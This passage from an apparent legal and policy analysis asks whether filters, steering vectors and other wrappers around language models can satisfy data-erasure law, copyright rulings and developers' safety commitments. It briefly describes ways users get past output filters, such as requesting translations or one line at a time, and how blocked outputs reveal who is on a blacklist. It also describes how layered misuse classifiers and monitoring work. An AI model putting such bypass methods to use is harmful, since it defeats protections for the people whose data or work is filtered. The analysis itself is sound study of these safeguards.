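- It commits to deleting the data permanently if or when that becomes possible.

The ICO wrote this under an earlier data protection law, but it still uses the idea for backups. A company that deletes a customer's record from its live database may still have a copy on a backup that it will overwrite in a few months. Until then, the company must not use that copy.

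The regulator, now called the Information Commission, published expectations for developers of generative AI on 8 October 2026, including on people's data rights. Jameson's *Mind the gap* finds that British and EU guidance broadly align but differ in practical detail. The four conditions were written for stored records, and applying them to models takes some interpretation.

The condition about use causes the most trouble. A backup sits idle, but the software runs a model's weights for every reply, even one about a recipe. Since the weights that encode the address also affect other outputs, the company arguably uses the address every time. That reading seems too strict, because a recipe doesn't affect the person who complained. A narrower reading would count only requests about that person. In the filtering developer's service, the model writes out the address and the software discards it.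 In the steering developer's service, the model usually refuses instead of writing it. So the steering developer comes closer to putting the address beyond use, even though the two companies hold identical weights.

The commitment to delete is easier to apply, and it distinguishes companies that are delaying erasure from those that are refusing it. Retraining is expensive but already possible, so a company can't claim to be waiting for a scientific breakthrough. It can promise to leave the address out of the training data for its next model, which costs far less than a special training run.

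| Developer | No use affecting the person | No access for others | Security | Commitment to delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Doubtful, because the model still writes the address and the filter may miss a rewording | Met if the weights stay in-house and every interface has the filter | Must cover the weights and the blocked text | Leave the address out of the next model |
| Steering | Closer, because the model usually refuses before writing the address | Met if the weights stay in-house and no customer can switch off the vector | Must cover the weights and the steering settings | Leave the address out of the next model |
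| Rectifying | Depends on the module; a corrector like CURE looks up the stored address whenever someone asks | Met if the weights stay in-house and the module stays attached | Must cover the weights, the module and any stored facts | Leave the address out of the next model |
| Retraining | Met if nobody runs the old model | Met if no one else holds a copy of the old weights | Must cover archived weights and training data | Set a date for destroying the archives |

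The retraining developer fits the conditions best. Its new model doesn't need them, but the company probably still has the old weights and training data in an archive, which is very like a backup tape and is the kind of storage the ICO had in mind. The other three developers want to apply a rule for idle copies to the copy they use every day.

### The Digital Omnibus

EU legislators may soon settle part of the question. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It includes an exception that would let companies process special categories of data while developing and operating AI, subject to conditions in a new Article 9(5).

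Under the Commission's text, a company must take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If it still finds such data in a training dataset, an AI system or a model, it must remove the data. If removal would take "disproportionate effort", the company must instead, without undue delay, effectively protect the data from being used to produce outputs and from reaching third parties.

This wording treats removal and suppression as different. Suppression is a fallback for companies that cannot reasonably remove the data, which would be unnecessary if protecting the outputs already counted as removal. The proposal therefore supports the filtering developer's claim that suppression can be lawful, but it undermines any claim that suppression is deletion.

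The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to delegations in February 2026, and the member states agreed their position on 21 October, as the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German summary of that position, explains that sensitive data may be present in training data only incidentally and as a residue. Under that position, a company that finds such data must delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties.

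"Technically impossible" is a much stricter standard than "disproportionate effort". A developer that still has its training data can always delete the sensitive parts and retrain, so removal is expensive but never strictly impossible. Under the Commission's wording, the cost of retraining would usually justify a filter. Under a strict reading of Cornelißen's summary, only companies that couldn't retrain at any price could use a filter instead. It would be surprising if the member states intended that, since their position otherwise makes AI training easier, so the exact wording of the final law will matter a great deal.

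In both versions, the duty begins when the company finds the data, which gives it a reason not to look. The EDPB tries to address this in its guidelines by asking companies to monitor outputs constantly, but a company could do this carefully and still learn little about what else the weights contain.

Latvia objected to the exception in comments published by the Council of the EU, arguing that the GDPR is supposed to be neutral between technologies and that an exception for AI alone could fragment the law. A hospital database and a chatbot might hold the same diagnosis under different rules. The objection has some force even though the hospital can delete one entry and the chatbot's developer can't, because the exception would reward companies for choosing a technology from which they cannot delete data. Cornelißen reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position,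 though Germany's main complaint was about the protection of trade secrets.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council and the Commission, so any part of the text could change. Even if Article 9(5) passes unchanged, it will cover sensitive data and not ordinary home addresses. Developers would doubtless argue, though, that a filter good enough for someone's medical history is also good enough for their address.

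### California and the capability to output

California takes a different approach to whether a model contains personal data. A 2024 bill, AB 1008, amended the state's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, effective January 2025. Under the amended law, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed files, encrypted files, and AI systems "capable of outputting" personal information.

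This rejects Hamburg's argument almost directly. If the system can produce the information, it doesn't matter that no weight identifies anybody. But under this test, it also seems that developers could comply by adding a filter. If the filtering developer's service can no longer output the address, perhaps the service no longer contains it, and the company has nothing left to delete.

The word "systems" supports this argument. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a system with a perfect filter lacks the capability even if the model inside it has it. A company could argue that the legislature chose to regulate systems and that its system complies.

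The neighboring examples support the opposite reading. An encrypted file reveals nothing to someone without the key, but the law still treats it as a format in which personal information can exist. Similarly, a filtered model still contains the information, and someone with the right access can get it out. The company has that access because its engineers can run the model without the filter. If "capable" covers what the company could make its system do, the filter makes no difference, but the amendment doesn't define the word.

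On the second reading, the developers who use steering or a rectifying module are no better off, because their engineers can switch off the vector or detach the module just as easily. On the first reading, whether any of the three developers complies depends on how reliably its wrapper works, since a system that gives out the address once in a hundred attempts can still disclose it.

The person in the running example may not have a right to deletion under California law, in which case it wouldn't matter whether suppression satisfies it. The right covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and the developer took this address from the web. The law also excludes much publicly available information. Someone would have a much stronger claim if they had typed their own address into a chatbot and the company had then trained on the conversation.

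### When the data are false

When a chatbot makes false statements about someone, the GDPR gives that person a right to rectification as well as erasure, and blocking the statements is a poor substitute for correcting them.

In April 2024, the Austrian privacy organization noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the same person.

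In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, this time in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had said he was convicted of murdering two of his children. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer told the story. noyb argued that OpenAI might still be processing the false information internally, and that hiding it from users didn't end the violation. It asked the Norwegian data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model.

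The two complaints call for different remedies. A refusal doesn't satisfy someone who wants the correct date of birth to appear. The rectifying developer could do better than the filtering developer, because its corrector can replace the wrong date in a draft with the right one and leave the rest of the reply alone. The model's weights would still favor the wrong date, but users would get an accurate answer.

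Holmen's case is harder because the murder story was probably never in the training data. If so, there is no document to delete, and a model retrained on the same data might invent something similar. noyb's demand for adjustments to the model makes sense as a demand for different behavior, but it is hard to say what the developer would remove. The CNIL accepts that people may object to harmful inventions of this kind, including false claims that they committed crimes. Suppression, whether by a wrapper or by changing the weights, may be the only remedy that anyone can specify for such inventions.

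### Keeping the address in order to hide it

A word-list filter has to store what it blocks, so a developer who uses one to answer a request to delete someone's address makes a new record of that address. Unlike the weights, this record is easy to read, and anyone who steals the list gets the names and addresses of the people who asked for them to be deleted.

The company could store a hash instead, a code calculated from the text by a formula that is practically impossible to reverse. The software would calculate the hash of each address in a reply and compare it with the stored one. A hash alone doesn't help much, because there are few enough addresses for a thief to try them all. If a country has 30 million addresses, a thief whose computer calculates a million hashes per second can find the match within 30 seconds. Adding a secret key to the formula prevents this, as long as the thief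 doesn't steal the key too. The software must also convert addresses to the same form before hashing them, because "14 Elm Street" and "fourteen Elm St." would otherwise have different hashes.

People can also infer who is on a blacklist from a chatbot's outputs. Suppose a chatbot gives out the addresses of most people in a town but refuses for one person. The refusal shows that this person probably complained, and that the company had something to hide. This is roughly how users found the names that ChatGPT blocked in 2024. The CNIL warns that a blacklist can make membership inference easier, because it changes the pattern of outputs for the people on it. The CNIL asks companies to assess that risk and keep the list secure.

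The CNIL recommends general rules where producing personal data isn't the purpose of the system, and a blacklist where such rules won't work. Under a general rule, software recognizes a certain type of personal detail in a reply, such as names or addresses, and replaces it no matter whose it is. If the filtering developer blocked all private home addresses, it wouldn't need a blacklist, and nobody could tell who had complained. The rule would also protect people who don't know that the chatbot has their address. But it would make the service less useful, because the software has to distinguish private houses from shops and museums and will sometimes get it wrong.

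The other wrappers have the same problem to different degrees. CURE's corrector stores the forbidden facts themselves, and GUARD-IT stores averages derived from them. A general refusal vector stores neither, but the developer still needs a way to decide when to apply it.

The law allows such records in some cases. California lets a business keep a confidential record of deletion requests for limited purposes, such as making sure it doesn't sell the person's information later. The EDPB suggests that companies keep opt-out lists of people who don't want their data scraped, which requires information that identifies those people. The CNIL allows companies to use the extra details people supply with a request, but only to carry out that request. A blocked address held under these conditions is easier to justify than one in a marketing database, because the company keeps it for the benefit of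 the person it belongs to.

Even the developer that retrains its model may need to keep a list of what to exclude. It has removed every copy of the address from its training data, but the web pages they came from may still be online. Without the list, it may collect the address again the next time it scrapes the web.

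## Model destruction orders and copyright cases

European regulators sometimes accept a filter when one person asks a company to erase an address. In consumer protection and copyright cases, whether a filter is enough depends on what the company did wrong. The company may have built a model from data it had no right to use, the model may contain an unlawful copy of someone's work, or the service may deliver such a copy to users. A filter only affects what users receive, so it helps most with the third problem.

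### Orders to destroy a model

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had misled customers about its use of face recognition, used their photos to develop the technology, and kept photos it had promised to delete. The 2021 settlement, *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy all "Affected Work Product" and confirm this in a sworn statement. It defined the term as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" that the company had collected from the app's users.

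This definition depends on how the company made the model, not on what the model contains or produces. A filter can't change how the model was made, so it can't satisfy the order. It is also hard to see what a filter would block, since a face recognition model reports whether two pictures show the same person and doesn't output the photos it was trained on. Those photos gave the company a more accurate model, and a filter would leave that accuracy in place.

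The law firm Skadden (2021) asked whether a company that misused data should be allowed to keep models that don't contain the data. Under this order it may not, so the dispute between Hamburg and the EDPB over whether weights contain personal data would make no difference. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) reports that Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, compared the remedy to making a company give up money it earned by deceiving customers. According to the JOLT Digest, Commissioner Rohit Chopra called it an "important course correction" because Google and Facebook had paid $170 million and $5 billion in earlier settlements but kept their algorithms.

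Editing the weights wouldn't satisfy the order either. The edited model would start from the old weights, so the company would still have developed it "in part" using the photos, however closely it matched a model retrained without them. If the company trained a rectifier on the photos, it would have to destroy that too. The company could comply by destroying the old model and training a new one without using the photos or the old model.

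The order let Everalbum keep a user's face embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from pictures of a face, if that user gave express consent within the 90 days. It made no such exception for models, presumably because a company can sort embeddings by user but can't sort weights that way.

The FTC used the same remedy in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The agency alleged that their weight-loss app had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any models or algorithms built with it.

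The FTC alleged that a face recognition system used by the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. A better filter might have prevented some of the harm, since it came from the model's outputs. But in a 2023 settlement, the FTC required Rite Aid to delete the system's images and any models or algorithms derived from them, and banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

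All three orders came from settlements, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed these terms on a company that contested them. The words "in part" would be very harsh if the FTC applied them to a large language model, because a company would have to destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars over one wrongly collected address. Bogen and colleagues consider it extreme to read European law as requiring a company to erase a whole model at one person's request. The FTC's remedy is easier to defend when much of the model's training data was wrongly obtained.

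Unlearning might one day offer a compromise. *Machine Unlearning*, an undated note by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, compares it to restitution, a remedy that restores things to their earlier state, but adds that unlearning had not yet appeared in legal opinions.

### Song lyrics in the weights

Copyright owners usually have to show that someone copied their work, so a model's contents matter more. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known authors. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in reply to simple requests. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court essentially upheld GEMA's claims on 11 November 2025, granting an injunction and holding OpenAI liable for damages.

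CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that the court found both the storage of lyrics in the model's weights and their reproduction in ChatGPT's replies unlawful. The court compared the lyrics with the replies and concluded that the matches were too long and complex to be chance, so the model must have memorized them. EU law gives authors control over reproduction of their work "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". The lyrics were still reproduced in the weights even though the weights express them as probabilities and not as lines of text.

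OpenAI relied on the exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyze them. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court applied the exception to preparing training data but not to training the model itself. The court also held OpenAI responsible rather than its users. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court reasoned that OpenAI chose the training data and ran the models, while users had typed only simple prompts.

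*GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a case summary, reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. If the four developers' model had memorized these songs instead of an address, a perfect output filter would stop the lyrics from reaching users, but the weights would still store them. Steering vectors and rectifiers would also leave the lyrics in the weights. The filter might even create a new problem, because an unhashed word list would be a more obvious copy of the lyrics than the weights are.

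The developer that retrains its model would comply on both points, but retraining may not be necessary. The ban on storage covers infrastructure in Germany, so a company that kept its weights in another country and filtered the lyrics out of its German service might comply without changing the weights.

GEMA showed that the lyrics were in the model by getting ChatGPT to output them. If a filter had already been blocking that output, the weights would still have held the same copy, but GEMA would have needed another way to prove it.

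The same court applied this reasoning to music in 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, whose model generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court treated memorization in the model as an infringement separate from those in training and in the outputs. The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still hold a recognizable picture or song. Suno must also disclose information about its profits, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de. Neither judgment is final. The Suno ruling could still be challenged at the end of July 2026, according to the report, and OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

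### An image generator that isn't a copy

A week before the Munich judgment on ChatGPT, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about a different model. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty withdrew its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, as Tobitt (2025) reports. It still argued that the model's weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability had unlawfully brought into the country.

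According to Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025), Getty argued that it only had to show that making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in Britain. It didn't try to prove that the weights contained its pictures. This resembles the FTC's approach, in which the objection is to how a company made its model. The judge rejected Getty's argument, holding that an infringing copy has to be a copy. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) explains that, on the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored Getty's pictures.

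The Suno ruling conflicts with the London ruling, but less directly than The Freelance says. The Munich court had evidence that the models had reproduced particular songs, while Getty chose a legal argument that didn't require such evidence. A British court could accept the London ruling and still find that a different model, one that reproduces a song on request, contains a copy of it.

Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) previewed the Court of Appeal hearing, due in November 2026. If Getty's argument succeeds, a model could be an infringing copy without containing any of the works it was trained on. Neither filters nor edits to the weights would then help, because they don't change how the company made the model.

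Even so, the ruling might not cover every version of Stable Diffusion. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability brought the weights into Britain only with the downloadable version. The web version ran on servers abroad, so it would presumably not infringe. Two services running identical weights could therefore have different legal positions if only one had sent the weights to Britain.

### How easily the text comes out

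Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that more than a hundred pending lawsuits accuse generative AI companies of infringing copyright. They argue that existing US statutes and cases give little help in deciding whether weights are a copy. They expect courts to take a practical approach and find a copy of a work only if it is easy to get the model to output that work, a result they call unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these cases, including Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, but had no clients as of July 2026.

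Extraction can be a matter of probability. Suppose a verse is 50 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, provided the earlier ones were correct. The probability of getting the whole verse in one attempt is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If each token has a probability of 90%, the result is about 0.5%. At that rate, someone who asked a thousand times would still almost certainly get the verse at least once, so a court would have to decide how many attempts still count as straightforward.

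Wrappers make this approach harder to apply. If a steering vector lowers the probability of each token in the verse from 99% to 90%, the weights stay the same, but the verse becomes much harder to get from the service. As with California's test of what a system is capable of outputting, whether the model counts as a copy depends on whether the court considers what a user can extract or what an engineer can extract with the wrapper switched off. If the court considers what a user can extract, a steering vector may be enough to stop the model from counting as a copy.

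The legal definition of a copy gives some support to the engineer's perspective. Under the US Copyright Act, a work can be fixed in an object even if people need a machine to perceive it. A film on a disc is one example, and it stays on the disc even if the player is locked. A language model differs from a disc player because it has to predict a text one token at a time and may not reproduce it reliably. The Act doesn't specify how reliable the machine has to be.

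### US cases in which a filter counted

In October 2023 Concord, Universal Music and other publishers sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, over song lyrics. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is going on, to stop Claude from reproducing their lyrics and to stop Anthropic from using the lyrics for training.

The two sides settled the first request in an agreement that the judge approved in January 2025. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails and to apply similar ones to future models and products. It may change them as long as it doesn't make them materially less effective. If the publishers find that the guardrails aren't working, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate.

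This agreement concerns the deployed system, so Anthropic must keep filtering even if it replaces the weights, whereas an order to retrain one model might not apply to the next one. The agreement doesn't show that filters are legally sufficient, because Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing and the court didn't have to decide the point. The request about training remained in dispute. The judge rejected it in March 2025 because the publishers hadn't shown that they would suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, and the lawsuit continued.

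*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors, comes closer to a ruling on filters. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that using the authors' books to train the models behind Claude was fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. For the purposes of the ruling, he accepted the authors' contention that the trained models held compressed copies of their books. He noted that Anthropic had placed software between the models and the public to filter users' requests and the models' replies. The authors didn't allege that any infringing text had reached a user, and Alsup said they would have a different case if it had.

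By keeping the text from users, the filter stopped individual infringements and also made it easier for Anthropic to defend the training and the copies that Alsup assumed were in the weights. Fair use depends partly on what a company does with a copy and how that affects the market for the original, and a chatbot that outputs whole novels could replace sales. The Munich court had no equally broad exception to apply and treated memorized lyrics as unlawful in themselves. The two courts could therefore disagree about whether a company may keep a weights file even if they agreed about what it contains.

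Alsup also held that fair use didn't excuse Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books. Anthropic later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which requires it to destroy the pirated files but not its models. The FTC had demanded that Everalbum destroy its models as well, partly because it wanted to deprive the company of the benefits of its conduct, while the authors suing Anthropic settled for money and the destruction of the files. Their settlement released Anthropic from past claims but didn't cover claims about infringing outputs, so Anthropic still has good reason to keep its filters working.

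### Articles fetched from the web

In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains about Google's chatbot Gemini. The disputed text may never have been in the model's weights, because Gemini can retrieve news articles from the web and use them to answer questions. A Hungarian court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice, and it is the EU court's first case on generative AI. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) gave the judges independent advice on 3 November 2026.

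He considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles. He still discusses training and the trained model, but warns that some of his views on them are provisional. His main advice is about retrieval. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release in Spanish, summarizes his view that retrieving articles and reusing them in answers can infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances.

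Retraining the model would not fix this, just as it would not affect an address that a chatbot looks up, so Google would have to change the software around the model. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* takes the opinion as a signal that developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles. A filter on the final answer might not be enough to do that, because Szpunar says that retrieval may itself involve technical copies, some of which may be legally relevant. Blocking the publisher's site before retrieval would prevent copying both during retrieval and in the answer.

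The opinion doesn't bind the court, whose judges had not ruled when EconoTimes published *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026) on the day the opinion was released. Even if the judges follow the opinion, their ruling would not settle whether memorized text in weights is a copy under EU law. The appeal in GEMA's case against OpenAI raises that question directly.

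### Is filtering the output enough?

Copyright gives owners control over certain acts, such as copying a work or making it available to the public. If a company's only unlawful act is giving lyrics to users, it stops infringing when it stops giving them out. Retraining the model would cost far more than blocking the lyrics and would do little for the songwriter. On this view, a language model is like a photocopier in a library. It can produce an unlawful copy, but the library only has to prevent people from misusing it.

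The comparison to a photocopier works if the model can imitate a song only when a user pastes in the lyrics, but not if the model has memorized them, because a photocopier has no songs stored in it. In the second case, the songwriter can reply that the copy in the weights infringes copyright even if no one sees it, just as a pirated film does when its owner keeps it in a locked drawer.

That reply depends on three conditions that the courts have not settled. The weights must count as a copy, which the Munich court accepted for the songs before it and the London court rejected for Getty's pictures. The copying must not fall under an exception, though Alsup found that it did. The company must also keep or distribute the weights somewhere the law applies. If all three conditions hold, a filter can't cure the infringement. Otherwise, the owner may have a claim only over the outputs.

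Filters also have to work. Lyrics are easier to recognize than an address because they are longer and have a standard wording, but a user may get around a filter by asking for a translation or for one line at a time. Bogen and colleagues think that suppression methods are unlikely to achieve perfect legal compliance. Every verse that gets through could be a new infringement, so the complaint procedure in the Concord agreement matters as much as the promise to filter.

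A US court might order a company to destroy its model even when only the outputs infringe copyright. The Copyright Act allows judges to order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of unlawful copies and of articles used to reproduce them. The New York Times asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models under this provision when it sued in December 2023. A judge could treat a model's weights as equipment for making copies without deciding that the weights are themselves a copy. But the judge doesn't have to order destruction, and a company whose filter reliably keeps the text from users would have a strong argument for keeping its model.

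## Whether a wrapper can fulfil a safety commitment

Legislators and courts impose duties about personal data and copyright. AI developers also bind themselves, by publishing commitments about the most dangerous things their models might do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer chooses the words, so whether a wrapper is enough depends largely on what it promised. These commitments come in three kinds:

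- A capability promise is about the model: "Our model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon."
- An access promise is about the service: "Nobody can get that help from our products."
- A risk promise is about the world: "Our products do not raise the chance of a biological attack above a certain level."

Suppose the filtering developer's model can produce dangerous virology instructions, and the developer blocks every reply on the subject. The developer can't make the capability promise, because the weights still produce the instructions and the filter only discards them. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the filter masks the capability. The developer may be able to keep the access promise if the filter covers every product and practically never fails. A steering vector or a rectifier would leave the developer in the same position.

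A filter can keep the risk promise while breaking the access promise. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get help with a weapon, the filter fails to stop 1% of them, and the model's help raises a person's chance of carrying out an attack by 0.1 percentage points. The expected number of extra attacks is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year, or one a century, compared with one a year without the filter. A developer that had promised to stay below one extra attack in fifty years would keep that promise, even though ten people a year would get past the filter.

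Suppose the next model is more helpful and raises each person's chance by one percentage point. With the same filter, the expected number rises to one attack a decade. To get back to one a century, the developer has to cut the filter's failure rate from 1% to 0.1%. So the same wrapper can be good enough for one model and too weak for the next. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones with much precision, which is the main weakness of risk promises.

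### How three companies word their commitments

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model reaches the High level in biology, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

OpenAI measures a model's capability without its safeguards, so a filter can't lower the measured capability. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests should include further training, because outsiders could train the model further too.

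OpenAI considers filters at the next stage, when it writes a separate report on the ways severe harm could happen, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It can argue that the model refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), that monitoring will catch malicious users in time, or that only trusted people have access. OpenAI writes that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability", and its commitment is to limit risk. It won't deploy a High-capability model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

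Misuse filters are not required in every area. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, points out that High capability in AI self-improvement triggers only security controls.

A harder case for the framework came in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra was the company's first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended targets, without step-by-step human guidance. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards for the release, so it openly gave up any promise about capability and relied on controlling the risk. It was already rewriting the framework by August, according to Constantin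 (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, who puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Wrappers take less work to prepare than retraining, but some need substantial computing power to run.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework takes a similar approach. Version 3, from September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". The company therefore disregards filters when it assesses whether a model has reached a level, and counts them afterwards, when it has to show that a deployment is acceptably safe. The framework lists misuse filtering and detection among the possible safeguards, alongside safety training, which changes the weights.

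Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explicitly accepts classifiers as safeguards. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report lists evidence about each model's capabilities separately from the mitigations, then assesses the remaining risk. But the policy doesn't specify whether the capability tests use a model without its safeguards. The October 2024 version did call for testing models without safety mechanisms that could hide the models' capabilities.

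That omission matters because a test run behind a filter measures the deployed system. A company could truthfully report a low score and still leave readers thinking the model lacks the capability. Anthropic may well keep testing unprotected models, but outsiders can't hold it to a rule that is no longer in the policy.

A wrapper can also go from inadequate to adequate because the company has lowered its standard. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI admits it publicly, and its safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its original policy had committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The rewritten policy separates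 the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

### Anthropic's filters against weapons misuse

Anthropic's commitment on chemical and biological weapons is the clearest example of a safety commitment that includes a wrapper. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. These protections include classifiers at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", along with attack testing, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls.

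Anthropic first activated the wrapper's protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model was capable enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out, so it could no longer promise that the model lacked the capability.

Anthropic (2026) still has its October 2024 plan for the protections on its policy page. The plan has four layers:

1. Access controls decide which safeguards apply to which customers.
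2. Classifiers check prompts and replies in real time. They update their score for a reply as the model produces each token, so the software can step in before the reply is complete.
3. Slower monitoring runs afterwards. A small, cheap model might scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one.
4. When someone finds a new jailbreak, staff retrain the classifiers against it. If they can't do so immediately, they can change the model's prompt to reinforce its safety rules.

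All four layers can operate without altering Claude's weights, although Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse. The access controls depend on the model retaining the capability. Trusted customers can get exemptions from the classifiers, but an exemption would be useless to a vaccine laboratory if Anthropic had removed the relevant biology from the model.

Anthropic's recommended standard is a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using a product or stealing the weights. It doesn't describe the purpose of these filters as a promise about access, though people probably would in everyday language. Anthropic expects to meet the standard continuously but declines to guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

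A case from September 2026 shows the difference between a strict access promise and a risk promise. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company blocked multiple accounts that had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. This is evidence that the later layers catch people, but also that they don't meet a strict access promise, since the accounts had already been using the models. Whether they meet a risk promise depends on how much useful help the users got before they were blocked.

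This commitment depends mostly on the classifiers. When Anthropic revised its security standard in May 2025, it reasoned that the danger came from many users reaching an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests, than through theft. For a more advanced threshold, which covers new kinds of weapons, Anthropic recommends the same sort of measures at a higher standard, so that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably.

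### Holding back a model until its filter is ready

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower AI development and describing steps the company had already taken. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". The company had found that the classifiers didn't yet meet the standard it thinks more capable models require.

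Some coverage treats this pause and another decision as one. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) covers the pause on releases, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) covers a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. The training delay concerns a model that doesn't exist yet. The release pause is more relevant to wrappers, because the classifiers held up the launches.

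Anthropic therefore treats the model and its filter as a single product for this commitment, and either part can delay a launch. This is what one would expect from a promise to limit risk, because a more capable model needs a filter that fails less often. Waiting for the filter also makes the commitment more credible, because a company that thought its classifiers were only for show would have had little reason to give up the revenue.

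The pause applies only to general release, so it does not by itself stop Anthropic's staff from using a model. Amodei describes a separate delay to the full internal deployment of one frontier model, during which the company limited the model's use and strengthened monitoring and controls. Internal users need different wrappers from the public, and a filter built for one group may not address the risks from the other. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also matches safeguards to the stage, with sandboxes (isolated test environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse at scale once a model is public.

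The pause was also voluntary. Anthropic's policy allows it to pause even when it has not committed to doing so, and the company itself decides when the classifiers are good enough. One cautious decision is little reassurance to someone who doubts the company's judgment.

### What the EU Code of Practice accepts

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm from weapons or cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act.

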